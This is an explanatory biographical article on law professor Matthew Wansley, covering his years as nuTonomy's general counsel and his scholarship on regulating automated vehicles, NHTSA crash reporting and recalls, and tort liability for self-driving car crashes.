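# Matthew Wansley: from counsel at a self-driving startup to law professor

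## Career: Harvard, nuTonomy and Cardozo

Matthew Wansley is a professor at Yeshiva University's Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law in New York. He studies automated driving and, more broadly, how the law should treat a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. He also studies how investors fund startups, who controls those companies, and how their owners sell them. From 2016 to 2019, between two periods in academia, he was general counsel (chief lawyer) of nuTonomy, a startup that wrote software for self-driving cars.

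Wansley's work on risk began before he joined nuTonomy, so the job can't have prompted it. His time at nuTonomy, an automated driving startup, may have prompted some of his other writing.

### Before the startup

Wansley's curriculum vitae gives this sequence:

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2007 | B.A., Yale College |
| 2010 | J.D. (the US professional law degree), Harvard Law School |
| 2010–11 | Researcher, Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard University |
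| 2011–12 | Law clerk to Judge Scott Matheson, US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit |
| 2012 | Law clerk to Judge Edgardo Ramos, US District Court for the Southern District of New York |
| 2012–13 | Associate, Shapiro Arato (now Shapiro Arato Isserles) |
| 2013–16 | Climenko Fellow and Lecturer on Law, Harvard Law School |
| 2016–19 | General counsel, nuTonomy |
| 2019–22 | Assistant professor, Cardozo |
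| 2022–24 | Associate professor, Cardozo |
| 2024– | Professor, Cardozo |

Until 2016, Wansley followed a fairly standard route into American law teaching. Law clerks research cases and draft opinions for a judge. Matheson sits on an appeals court that covers six states in the West and the Great Plains, and Ramos sits on a federal trial court in New York. Shapiro Arato was a small New York firm specialising in appeals. The Climenko fellowship is Harvard's programme for people who want to become law professors. Fellows teach legal research and writing to first-year students and use the rest of their time to publish.

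Wansley published four articles before joining nuTonomy. The first, *Scaled Punishments* (2013), appeared in a criminal law journal. *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* (2015), *Virtuous Capture* (2015) and *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) were about regulation, and the last addressed technologies with unknown risks. None of the titles mentions cars or venture capital. So he came to nuTonomy with a developed interest in regulating new technology but no visible record of writing about startups.

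### nuTonomy

Karl Iagnemma and Emilio Frazzoli founded nuTonomy in 2013. Both had directed MIT robotics labs, and the company's technology was based on almost a decade of research there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *nuTonomy to Test World's First Fully Autonomous Taxi Service in Singapore*. nuTonomy put its software into electric cars built by other companies and hoped to run them as taxis that people would call by phone. It raised $3.6 million in its seed round, the first small investment from outside.

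The technology nuTonomy wanted to sell differs from that in most new cars, and much of Wansley's later work depends on the difference. Dunmoyer (2024), in a policy paper on Texas, describes the scale engineers use, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with steering or with speed. At level 2 it handles both at once, for instance staying in its lane while keeping its distance from the car in front, but the driver must supervise the whole time. At level 3, the first "eyes-off" level, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the human has to take over when it signals. At level 4 the car needs no human within certain places and conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

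Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. From level 3 up, the technology is an automated driving system, because nobody has to watch the road while it is on. Wansley's earlier articles use "autonomous vehicle" for a vehicle with such a system, which means the same as "automated vehicle." A robotaxi, a driverless vehicle that paying passengers can hail, needs at least level 4.

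nuTonomy was aiming at robotaxis, though its test cars always carried people who could intervene. It began testing on roads in December 2014 and did most of that testing in Singapore, according to the City of Boston. On 25 August 2016 it opened a trial there to members of the public, and Korosec (2016), in *Self-Driving Taxis Hit the Streets of Singapore*, reported the company's description of it as the first public trial of a self-driving taxi anywhere. The trial was modest. Selected riders could take free trips in one-north, a small business district, with a backup driver and a second staff member in the car, as IBTimes UK's *nuTonomy vrooms past Uber and Google to launch world's first self-driving taxi* described. The curriculum vitae gives years without months, so it is unclear whether Wansley had started by then.

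In November 2016 the company announced that it would test next in Boston, starting with a single Renault Zoe in an industrial park on the waterfront, Fortune (2016) reported. Around the same time, it was still promising a commercial fleet in Singapore for 2018. The Boston tests expanded from the park to public streets in the surrounding Seaport District, and then to a pilot with passengers. The city required the company to follow city and state safety protocols. A trained safety driver sat behind the wheel, and a test engineer sat beside them to monitor the system. In June 2018 the city allowed tests on all its streets, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

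By then Delphi, a large supplier of car parts, had bought nuTonomy. Delphi (2017) announced on 24 October 2017 that it would pay $400 million upfront and about $50 million in earn-outs. The earn-outs were later payments that depended on milestones over three years, according to the Associated Press' *Delphi acquires self-driving startup nuTonomy for $450m* (2017). nuTonomy had 100 employees at the time, 70 of them engineers and scientists, and Delphi had an automated driving team of the same size. Together they had 60 test vehicles in Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore, Silicon Valley and Santa Monica, and planned to have 150 by the end of 2018. Delphi (2017) announced on 21 November that it had completed the purchase, and soon afterwards took the name Aptiv.

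The business took far longer to reach customers than its founders had forecast. In 2020 Aptiv and the carmaker Hyundai combined their automated driving work in a joint company, Motional, in which Aptiv has since sharply reduced its stake, according to Tech Brew (2026). Motional gave more than 100,000 pilot rides through the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, but it missed its 2022 target for a commercial driverless service and its losses grew, InsideEVs reported. Hyundai invested another $1 billion. Even so, Motional cut about 40% of its staff in a May 2024 restructuring, EVMagz reported.

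Motional began a commercial service without anyone at the wheel on 2 December 2026 in Las Vegas, through the Uber app and at ordinary Uber fares. It had already logged more than a million miles with safety operators (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*). The service started with a handful of cars (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). The launch came eight years after the date nuTonomy had given for Singapore and seven years after Wansley left.

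### What the general counsel did

A startup's general counsel usually handles many kinds of legal work, which can include contracts with partners and suppliers, employment, patents, insurance, investment rounds and any sale of the company. A company that tests cars on public streets also needs someone to get permission from the authorities and prepare for the legal consequences of a crash.

According to a profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, Wansley led automated vehicle regulation for Aptiv in California, Nevada, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Singapore after the 2017 sale. The list closely matches the company's test sites, with only Nevada added. He probably also worked on the Boston permissions and the sale to Delphi, since a general counsel would normally be involved in both, but this is an inference from his title.

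According to the same profile, his research interests while he was still at the company were business law and regulation, "especially the law of tech startups and venture capital markets". A list of his posts on bepress, a host for academic papers, also shows an affiliation with the Berkman Klein Center from 2018. This affiliation, which began while he was at nuTonomy, is the earliest dated sign of his second line of research.

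Wansley's remarks on how the job affected his research are hard to find, and most are in the first-page footnotes of his articles, where law professors list their posts and thank people. In *Beach Money Exits* (2019), his article on founders who accept an offer for their startup that is too low for its investors, he names his former post and adds that the views are his alone. He also thanks TechGC, a network of technology companies' general counsels, for organising a questionnaire on disagreements over selling a startup, and the members who answered it anonymously.

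The questionnaire is the most concrete link between the job and the scholarship, because people doing the work he had done supplied some of his evidence. He probably reached them through nuTonomy, though this is not stated. He probably also drafted part of the article before he left, because in the introduction he treats figures for 2017 as the latest and writes that it is "too early to tell" what they mean. Nothing in the opening pages, where he lays out the whole argument, supports reading the article as a comment on nuTonomy's own sale, which took place while he was its lawyer.

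In *Moonshots* (2022), Wansley explained how firms can finance very long projects, using automated vehicle companies as his main examples. His note in that paper again lists the post and the years without comment.

### Who regulates an automated vehicle

Aptiv needed someone to handle regulation in four states because American law divides the subject between the federal government and the states. Federal law usually covers the vehicle, while state law covers the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues safety standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it, which for software can mean an over-the-air update.

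States license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic rules. They also set most of the law of tort liability, the duty to pay for harm that the law attributes to you. Besides compensating victims, tort law gives people and companies who expect to pay for crashes a reason to prevent them. In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) writes that state tort law has traditionally played a fundamental part in controlling the risk of car crashes.

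An automated driving system doesn't fit neatly into the division between federal regulation of vehicles and state regulation of drivers, because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. To judge whether the software is safe, a federal regulator in effect has to judge how well it drives, which used to be the states' concern. In practice, both levels of government act. Boston and Massachusetts decided where nuTonomy could test and who had to be in the car. If one of those cars had hit someone, ordinary negligence law would have applied because Massachusetts had no new statute covering it, as a lawyer explained in an interview with My TechDecisions about the tests. Negligence depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, a standard that is awkward to apply to software.

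In 2021, the federal regulator NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (Wansley, 2024) examines how the agency combines those reports with recalls. His best-known federal subject therefore goes beyond his documented work for Aptiv, which was with states and with Singapore. He may well have dealt with NHTSA too, but the profile does not mention it.

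### Cardozo

Wansley joined Cardozo in 2019 and became a full professor in 2024. He is also faculty co-director of its Heyman Center on Corporate Governance. Reporters tend to consult him about cars. According to Cardozo School of Law, he spoke to *The New York Times* about NHTSA data on nearly 400 crashes in ten months involving cars with driver assistance. In slides for an advisory committee in October 2025, an official at the Massachusetts transport department listed him among a few voices the official found helpful on automated vehicles (MassDOT, 2025).

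His teaching covers both lines of research. His Cardozo faculty profile, *Matthew Wansley*, lists five courses: Contracts, Corporations, Law and AI, Torts, and Venture Capital. *The End of Accidents* (2021), his article on who should pay for crashes with automated vehicles, deals with tort law, and the regulation of driving software would naturally fit in Law and AI. Corporations and Venture Capital correspond to his articles on startups.

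Many professors teach Contracts, a standard first-year course, whatever they write about, so little can be inferred from Wansley teaching it. The subject is useful in his startup work, though, because investors protect themselves largely by contract, for example with a right to veto a sale. Much of *Beach Money Exits* is about why such a veto can fail when the founders are determined to sell.

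## How to regulate a technology whose risks are unknown

While a fellow at Harvard, Wansley asked why NHTSA had not regulated automated vehicles, the Food and Drug Administration had not regulated e-cigarettes, and the Environmental Protection Agency had not regulated fracking, which releases oil and gas by cracking rock with pressurised liquid. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), he blamed a mix of administrative law and interest-group politics. Agencies wait until they know enough to defend a rule, and by then the industry may be strong enough to stop it. In 2024, five years after leaving nuTonomy, he wrote about NHTSA again, proposing a plan that relies much more on monitoring cars already on the road.

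### Why agencies wait

When a technology is new, regulators can't answer basic questions about it, such as whether fracking contaminates groundwater or how automated vehicles will change the number of collisions. US law makes it hard for them to act without those answers. An agency must usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. The governing statute asks only for a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but judges have come to require reasoned explanations. A company that dislikes the rule can flood the agency with comments raising factual doubts that the agency doesn't know enough to rebut.

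Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have also required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of certain rules, and a White House office reviews the significant ones. For a new technology the estimates are mostly guesses, and the office has good reason to distrust them. Finally, judges can strike down a rule they find arbitrary, so an agency that expects to lose in court will tend to delay the rule and gather more evidence. Wansley argued that these hurdles are too high for emerging risks, but he took no position on whether they are too high for ordinary rules.

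Waiting to regulate does more harm because the politics change in the meantime. At first the companies may be startups with no lobbyists or trade association. A few years later they may have money, an association, friendly officials and a large workforce with a stake in the technology. The people who bear the risk are numerous and scattered, and each has little reason to organise. Wansley calls the result interest-group entrenchment, meaning that regulation becomes politically impossible before the agency is ready to act. He made the same argument about robotaxis in 2026.

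People's habits can also make a technology harder to regulate later. Wansley gives the hypothetical example of mobile phones turning out to cause cancer, though there is no evidence that they do. Restricting them would have been feasible in 1990, when the US had about five million subscribers. Now the public would resist even if the phone companies stayed silent. He is warier of this reason for regulating early, because a majority that likes a technology has a fair claim to keep it.

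Wansley worried that one early, vivid crash could turn people against automated vehicles, a technology that would save lives overall. He called this reverse entrenchment, and noted that the least careful company could cause it for the whole industry.

Wansley admitted that he could not prove these claims in the abstract. He relied on fracking and e-cigarettes as examples, and called his evidence on automated vehicles only suggestive. Two examples can show that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

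### Experiments and moratoria

Wansley wanted Congress to give agencies temporary powers to run experiments and impose moratoria. An agency would first have to show that a technology plausibly creates a significant risk. Its theory of harm would have to fit the existing science, but the agency would not need a study that had found the harm. Adding fluoride to drinking water would fail this test, because extensive research contradicts the fears about it.

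The agency would then organise a randomised experiment. Some participants would use the technology, some would not, and others would use it with various safety measures to test which measures worked. Outside the experiment, the agency could impose a moratorium or a milder limit to protect the experiment's validity and stop the industry from becoming entrenched before the results came in. Courts could check whether the risk was plausible and whether the agency's measures were suitably narrow and short, but they could not second-guess the experiment's design. Afterwards, the agency would have to make a rule in the ordinary way or lift the moratorium.

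He compared this with three other approaches:

- **Precautionary:** Regulators ban a technology until someone proves it safe. Wansley objects that this gives no clear answer when a technology creates some risks and reduces others, as automated vehicles do.
- **Common law:** Companies innovate freely and injured people sue, at least until regulators know more. But tort law generally covers only foreseeable injuries, insurers avoid risks they can't classify, and a startup may be bankrupt before its victims reach court. Companies also hold much of the information and have reasons to conceal it.
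- **Laboratory of democracy:** States try different rules and the federal government copies the best. Wansley fears that states will compete for business by weakening their rules. Because each state chooses its own policy, it is also hard to tell whether the policy or something else about the state caused the results.

Wansley listed several limits of his model. Experiments add little where the science is settled, as with asbestos. If a harm takes decades to appear, the moratorium would not really be temporary. An old technology with a newly discovered risk already has defenders. Experiments also can't settle disagreements about values.

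Wansley conceded that randomised experiments might be neither feasible nor ethical for catastrophic risks. This is a large gap, because mistakes about these risks would do the most harm. An agency could still impose a moratorium, but without an experiment there would be no obvious point at which to lift it.

### The 2016 plan for automated vehicles

Wansley made a general case for experiments but did not insist on one for self-driving cars. He saw no single factual question that NHTSA had to answer quickly, so a randomised experiment "may not be necessary." He wanted the agency to monitor the technology closely enough to intervene fast, and to control testing so that an early crash didn't set back the whole industry. The potential gain was large, since an early estimate put US road deaths in 2014 at 32,675 and driver error was widely said to cause about 93% of crashes.

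His most specific suggestion was to ban companies from testing Level 3 vehicles on public roads. Wansley worried that drivers who only had to take over on request would lose their skills or let their attention wander. French investigators had found similar problems in how pilots interacted with automation in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Google had tested Level 3 cars without a crash, but its engineers concluded that a passenger who might be reading or asleep could not take over in an emergency. The company switched to fully automated cars, while most large carmakers preferred to add automation gradually.

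Wansley noticed that Google might welcome a rule that held the carmakers back. He wrote only that the ban "may be" the best strategy and that the benefits of controlled testing, with a moratorium outside the tests, "might" justify intervention. Since Congress was unlikely to pass the statute he wanted, he proposed negotiated rulemaking as a fallback. In that process, an agency brings the interested parties together to agree on a draft before the usual comments and review. He thought the process suited automated vehicles because there were few companies and all wanted fewer deaths. The obstacle was their disagreement about Level 3. nuTonomy, which he joined after publishing the article, agreed with Google on that issue.

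### Crash reports and recalls

The 2024 article *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* begins with a weakness of ordinary safety standards, which can only test technology in a controlled environment. That works for brakes, because a stopping distance measured on a given surface is useful on most roads. But driving software has to handle countless combinations of weather, road layout and other people's behaviour. A test track contains only the situations that someone thought to put there, and a developer who knows the tests can tune the software to pass them.

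Rare situations, which engineers call edge cases, mostly turn up on real roads. A list of common human mistakes won't predict all of them. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes Wansley as saying that self-driving cars will make errors human drivers would not.

NHTSA had meanwhile found a way to act without writing new standards. In 2016 it issued guidance on how its enforcement powers apply to automated technology, including self-driving vehicles (NHTSA (2016)). The agency used its Standing General Order of 2021 to make companies report crashes, and it also pressed them to recall defective software. Wansley describes this as a bet that intense monitoring and a credible threat of recalls will push developers to prioritise safety. The approach also avoids much of the delay he described in 2016, because the agency is using powers it already has.

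In June 2022 NHTSA released the first crash data on driver assistance, which covered 392 crashes reported by a dozen carmakers, with Tesla accounting for nearly 70% of them, according to Michigan Public (2022). The companies did not have to report how many equipped vehicles they had on the road or how far those vehicles had travelled, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. But the agency learned about crashes much faster than before.

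Even the counts were hard to compare. Streetsblog USA's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) pointed out that Tesla's cars sent data automatically, while some other manufacturers relied on customers' claims. Honda told The Washington Times (2022) that its reports rested on "unverified customer statements." A company could therefore look safer because it knew less about its cars. Wansley commented on this data in the press, and Metz quoted him that month in *How Safe Are Systems Like Tesla's Autopilot?* (2022), which reported on how hard it is to verify companies' safety claims.

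Two of Wansley's three proposals would improve the data. One would equip all new vehicles with telematics, a data link that sends safety information to the manufacturer and receives software updates. The other would make crash reporting universal. Under his third proposal, if NHTSA finds from this information that a system creates an unreasonable risk, it should use a recall to make the developer restrict where the system can operate until the code is safer. Because it drives on fewer kinds of road, a taxi that stays on particular city streets will probably meet far fewer edge cases than a car that customers can take anywhere, as The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* explains.

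### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall of Autopilot, its driver assistance system, shows how this works in practice. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after several fatal crashes involving Autopilot since 2016. In June 2022 it moved to an engineering analysis, a stage that would let it demand a recall (Fortune, 2023). Investigators requested data from Tesla and other makers of driver assistance systems.

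Tesla then recalled 2 million vehicles (Ewing, Metz and Taylor, 2023, *Tesla Recalls Autopilot Software in 2 Million Vehicles*). According to NHTSA's summary of the defect, Autopilot's controls might in certain circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. Drivers could foreseeably stop paying attention and have avoidable crashes. Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update meant to make drivers more attentive.

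Wansley told The Washington Post that the recall was "a missed opportunity" (*Recalling Almost Every Tesla in America Won't Fix Safety Issues, Experts Say*, 2023). He said many of the crashes were happening on roads that could have cross traffic, and he had yet to hear an argument for letting people use Autopilot there. He thought NHTSA should have used the recall to keep Autopilot off those roads until Tesla had made it safer.

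The other two proposals would probably have changed less in this case. Teslas already had telematics, and the company was sending NHTSA crash data quickly, but the recall still came 28 months after the investigation began. The inattention that Wansley had feared at Level 3 also appeared at Level 2, in a product that the ban he proposed in 2016 would not have covered.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, objected to the word "recall" in 2023, calling it "anachronistic and just flat wrong," Fortune (2026) reported. NHTSA's leverage comes from the legal duty to remedy a defect, even though the word does sound odd for a software update.

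When NHTSA opened another investigation into Tesla in October 2024, Wansley suggested it might be linked to the company's reliance on cameras. Radar and lidar, which uses lasers, can help detect obstacles when visibility is poor. In remarks that Cardozo School of Law reproduced, he called Tesla's position on sensors "a bit of an outlier" and said it was worth investigating.

### Objections to both plans

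NHTSA may not have the capacity for either plan. *A Liability-Based Regulatory Framework for Vehicle Automation Technology* (2023) describes federal regulators as playing "recall whack-a-mole" with features that companies deploy faster than the agency can investigate. The Autopilot timetable supports this complaint. Better data would help investigators find a problem, but someone would still have to understand the software and challenge the company's explanation. The 2016 model would require more of agencies, which would have to design and run experiments themselves. Fodouop's proposal that NHTSA use the industry's data tracking and simulation tools to adapt its regulation repeatedly would also take considerable expertise.

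It is also unclear whether recalls make roads safer. The administrative law scholars Mashaw and Harfst write that recalls have "no demonstrable systemic effect on motor vehicle safety." This is a serious problem for the 2024 plan. Software recalls may be different, because owners often ignore a notice to visit a garage, whereas an over-the-air update can reach almost every car. The update must still fix the defect, and some safety advocates thought the Autopilot update didn't.

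Regulation can also lead to deaths by delaying a safer technology. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Steer Clear of Overregulating Autonomous Autos* warned about this early on, and there is now evidence of the harm a delay could do. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety research institute funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. A broad moratorium in 2016 could have postponed that benefit. Wansley's narrower ban on Level 3 testing would have spared the approach chosen by Google, whose project became Waymo. A recall that restricts one system causes even less delay, because it leaves other companies alone.

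A regulator that relies on recalls acts late. NHTSA can't order one until the cars are on the market (The Regulatory Review, *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023). In September 2026 the agency opened an investigation into openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles had killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026). Faster reporting might have prevented some of these crashes, but probably not the first.

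Wansley's own 2016 argument implies that the problem is worse, because by the time crash reports reveal a defect, the company may have the means to fight a restriction and millions of customers who like the feature. Unlike a recall, a moratorium avoids this.

### A letter from the Senate

Six senators wanted NHTSA to act earlier. In a letter of 18 April 2024, published by Senator Markey's office (2024), they cited Wansley's article twice under an earlier title, *Regulating Automated Driving*, first to support a sentence about crash investigations that led to recalls and again to support the point that many vehicles lack the equipment to collect complete crash data.

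The senators agreed with Wansley about limiting where these systems run, but they asked NHTSA to pair recalls with new regulations. A rule would bind every developer in advance, whereas a recall binds one company after evidence of a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't regulate carmakers, had also called for better oversight of systems that can run outside their intended conditions, in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). But a new rule has to get past the comments, cost-benefit analysis and court review that Wansley described in 2016.

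The letter also discussed a crash in October 2023 that resembled the one he had feared. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her 20 feet. Cruise issued a recall and halted operations nationwide, and California revoked its licence after finding that the company had misled regulators. Waymo kept operating, so at least in this case the reaction fell mainly on the company responsible.

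### Federal rules in late 2026

Since then the federal government has moved away from universal crash reporting. In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that companies would have to report less crash data, citing competition with China, according to Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here's Why That Matters*. The amended Standing General Order took effect on 16 June 2025 (Sedgwick (2025)). NHTSA later sought comments on extending and modifying the reporting again. Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety mission in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

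The data still has some of the gaps it had in 2022. When IIHS studied Waymo, it had to discard roughly a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor. IIHS wants NHTSA to make every automated vehicle company disclose its mileage, and Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

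Rulemaking has been slow. By July 2025 NHTSA had proposed several rules on automated vehicle technology and finalised one (Congressional Research Service, *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*). In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In July NHTSA's head told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A week later the administration was working on new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

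A planned NHTSA rulemaking would lead to tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable," according to the Office of Management and Budget. These sound like the controlled tests that Wansley considers inadequate, although NHTSA also wants measures that track safety outcomes. The rulemaking would begin by asking the public how to assess automated driving. NHTSA had already sought comments in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

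Six years of asking fits Wansley's account of why agencies wait. His claim that the industry then blocks regulation has less support. The 2025 changes came from an administration that wanted faster deployment for its own reasons. Waymo is asking for better crash data, even though it is one of the companies with the most to lose from strict rules.

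## Who should pay when an automated vehicle crashes

Tort liability can push a company to make its cars safer even if no agency has written a rule. In *The End of Accidents* (2021), Wansley argued that US tort law gives automated vehicle companies too little incentive to do so, because they can avoid paying when a human road user was careless. He proposed contact responsibility, under which a company pays for every crash in which its vehicle touches a person, another vehicle or property, regardless of fault. He had introduced the idea in a short April 2021 post, *Contact Responsibility as a Solution to AV Liability*.

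The rule would raise the legal bills of companies like nuTonomy, which he had left two years earlier. If his time there shaped this argument, it didn't make him protective of the industry.

### Crashes that someone else starts

Wansley began with data from automated driving on real roads. He concluded that the most advanced vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones that begin with another road user's mistake. For example, a driver might run a red light and hit an automated car that had the right of way. The automated car broke no rule, but a careful human might have noticed that the other car wasn't slowing down.

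By then, Waymo had disclosed every collision and minor contact from more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. Wansley may have used these disclosures as part of his evidence.

Newer figures fit the pattern. In the 2026 study that found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. So Waymo has made more progress on crashes for which it would usually be blamed than on those usually blamed on someone else. The 40% reduction suggests that a car can do something to avoid being hit from behind, perhaps by braking more gently. But Wansley's argument depends on a better system being able to prevent a fairly large number of the remaining crashes, and these figures don't show how many it could have prevented.

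Companies and their critics disagree about which crashes count as avoidable. When a parked driver opened a door into the path of a Zoox robotaxi, Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. After another crash, Waymo argued that its car had braked before the impact and that a human would have reacted later and hit harder. Koopman replies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that avoiding crashes depends on context as well as fast reactions. A careful driver passing a row of parked cars might already have slowed down or left more room for a door.

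The same disagreement affects safety statistics. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, points out that people sometimes claim "no fatal crashes" when they mean none that were the robotaxi's fault.

### Why shared fault weakens the incentive

Comparative negligence divides the cost of a crash according to how careless each side was. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019), for example, models a rule that sets a standard of care for each road user and divides the loss by how far each fell short of it. This seems fair, but it means that a company doesn't bear the full cost of a crash it could have prevented.

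The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Wansley's. A human driver collides with an automated vehicle and suffers $100,000 of harm. The driver is 70% at fault and the company 30%. The company could have prevented the crash for $40,000, which might be this crash's share of the cost of a software fix that prevents many others.

| Rule | What the company pays if the crash happens | Does it spend $40,000 to prevent it? |
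|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence that reduces the driver's compensation | $30,000 | No |
| Comparative negligence that bars a driver who was mostly at fault | $0 | No |
| Contact responsibility | $100,000 | Yes |

Under the first rule, the company saves $10,000 by letting the crash happen, and the driver is left with $70,000 of uncompensated harm. Together they lose $100,000, which the company could have prevented by spending $40,000. The company would pay its $30,000 share only if a court found it partly at fault, and a court might not do so if the car obeyed every traffic law.

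Under contact responsibility, a company would pay for a crash that causes $100,000 in damage rather than spend $150,000 to prevent it. Wansley accepts this result because he wants companies to make only the investments whose benefits exceed their costs.

By 2021 a growing number of scholars wanted to make it easier for injured people to win against automated vehicle companies. Wansley objected that these scholars either ignored comparative negligence or kept some version of it. The driver in the illustration would win more easily but still recover only $30,000.

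His rule would also spare courts from having to judge the design of driving software. In a typical design-defect case, the injured person has to show that a feasible, reasonable alternative design could have reduced or prevented the harm. In Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, the tort scholar Robert Rabin says that judges and juries are poorly equipped to decide this about driving software, particularly when machine learning keeps changing it. Under contact responsibility, courts would need to establish only that the vehicle touched something and how much harm the crash did.

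### Two rival proposals

In Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018), Rabin and Kenneth Abraham proposed a federal fund to compensate people injured by Level 4 or 5 vehicles. They modelled it on workers' compensation, in which employers pay for workplace injuries without a lawsuit over fault. Victims would give up the right to sue over defects. In return, they could receive unlimited medical expenses, up to $1 million for lost wages and up to $500,000 for certain lasting injuries. Manufacturers would pay into the fund according to market share at first, and later according to how much their own vehicles' crashes had cost it.

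This plan would start only once 25% of registered US vehicles were highly automated, though Abraham and Rabin were flexible about the figure. The country is far below that threshold, so the plan would not apply during the long period of mixed traffic that concerned Wansley. It would also exclude property damage and injuries caused by a vehicle owner's own negligence and, in rare cases, a pedestrian or cyclist who was largely responsible for the crash.

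They were undecided about the human driver in the illustration. One of their preferred options would let the driver claim from the fund. If the manufacturer's contributions fully reflected that claim, it would pay about $100,000 and invest in prevention. The other was compulsory no-fault insurance, under which the driver's own insurer pays. The manufacturer would then pay nothing, so it would have even less reason to invest in prevention than under ordinary comparative negligence.

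Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, found a problem with making manufacturers compensate victims at all. He modelled a future in which every vehicle is automated and every crash involves two of them. Suppose A and B each lose $25,000 when their cars collide. A's manufacturer pays B, B's manufacturer pays A, and both recover the money from their customers through a fee per mile. A is compensated for the $25,000 loss but pays $25,000 in fees, and so bears half of the crash's $50,000 cost. A would bear the same amount without any liability, so the rule gives A no extra reason to choose a safer car or travel less.

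Shavell's solution is for the manufacturers to pay the state. A and B would then each bear a $25,000 loss and pay $25,000 in fees, so each would bear the full $50,000 cost of the crash.

His criticism would apply to contact responsibility if two automated vehicles collided and each company paid only for the other side's losses. It matters less when automated vehicles share the road with human drivers. In the crash in the illustration, the company would pay $100,000 under either Shavell's rule or Wansley's, so it would have the same reason to prevent the crash. Under Shavell's rule, however, the money would go to the state, and the injured driver would have to rely on insurance. This would give the driver more reason to be careful, but many victims would find the rule hard to accept.

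### Objections to contact responsibility

People may take less care around automated vehicles if they know that the company will pay. In the illustration, comparative negligence leaves the careless driver with $70,000 of the loss, while contact responsibility leaves the driver with none. According to Fordham IPLJ's *Navigating the Legal Landscape* (2024), Wansley and Kyle Logue, who made a similar proposal, both argue that negligence law does a poor job of making people drive safely and that the pressure should be on manufacturers. Their argument is fairly convincing for serious crashes, since nobody wants to be injured even with full compensation, but less so for dents and scratches, where a payout can leave a careless driver no worse off.

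Some people might also crash into robotaxis on purpose to collect money. Wansley's rule applies regardless of fault or cause, so read literally, it would entitle them to payment. The vehicle's cameras and other sensors would make this fraud easier to prove than it usually is. An exception for deliberate crashes would probably reduce safety only slightly, but it would give companies a reason to allege fraud whenever a person did something strange.

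Using contact as the test can make companies liable for too little or too much. If a robotaxi stops without warning and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi's company owes nothing under the rule because its vehicle touched nothing. Ordinary negligence law would still have to cover such cases. In the 2023 Cruise crash, another vehicle had already hit the pedestrian before the robotaxi dragged her. Read literally, contact responsibility would make Cruise liable for the whole crash, including injuries from the first impact.

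The most consequential objection is that higher costs could slow the spread of a technology that prevents crashes. Fordham IPLJ warns that strict liability might deter manufacturers from building these vehicles, and adds that the law usually reserves it for inherently dangerous activities. Abraham and Rabin considered the same objection to their own plan but expected little effect, because the likely profits are so large and the costs would be more predictable than those of ordinary lawsuits. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who designed an earlier liability scheme for self-driving cars, was already concerned about unpredictability, according to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*.

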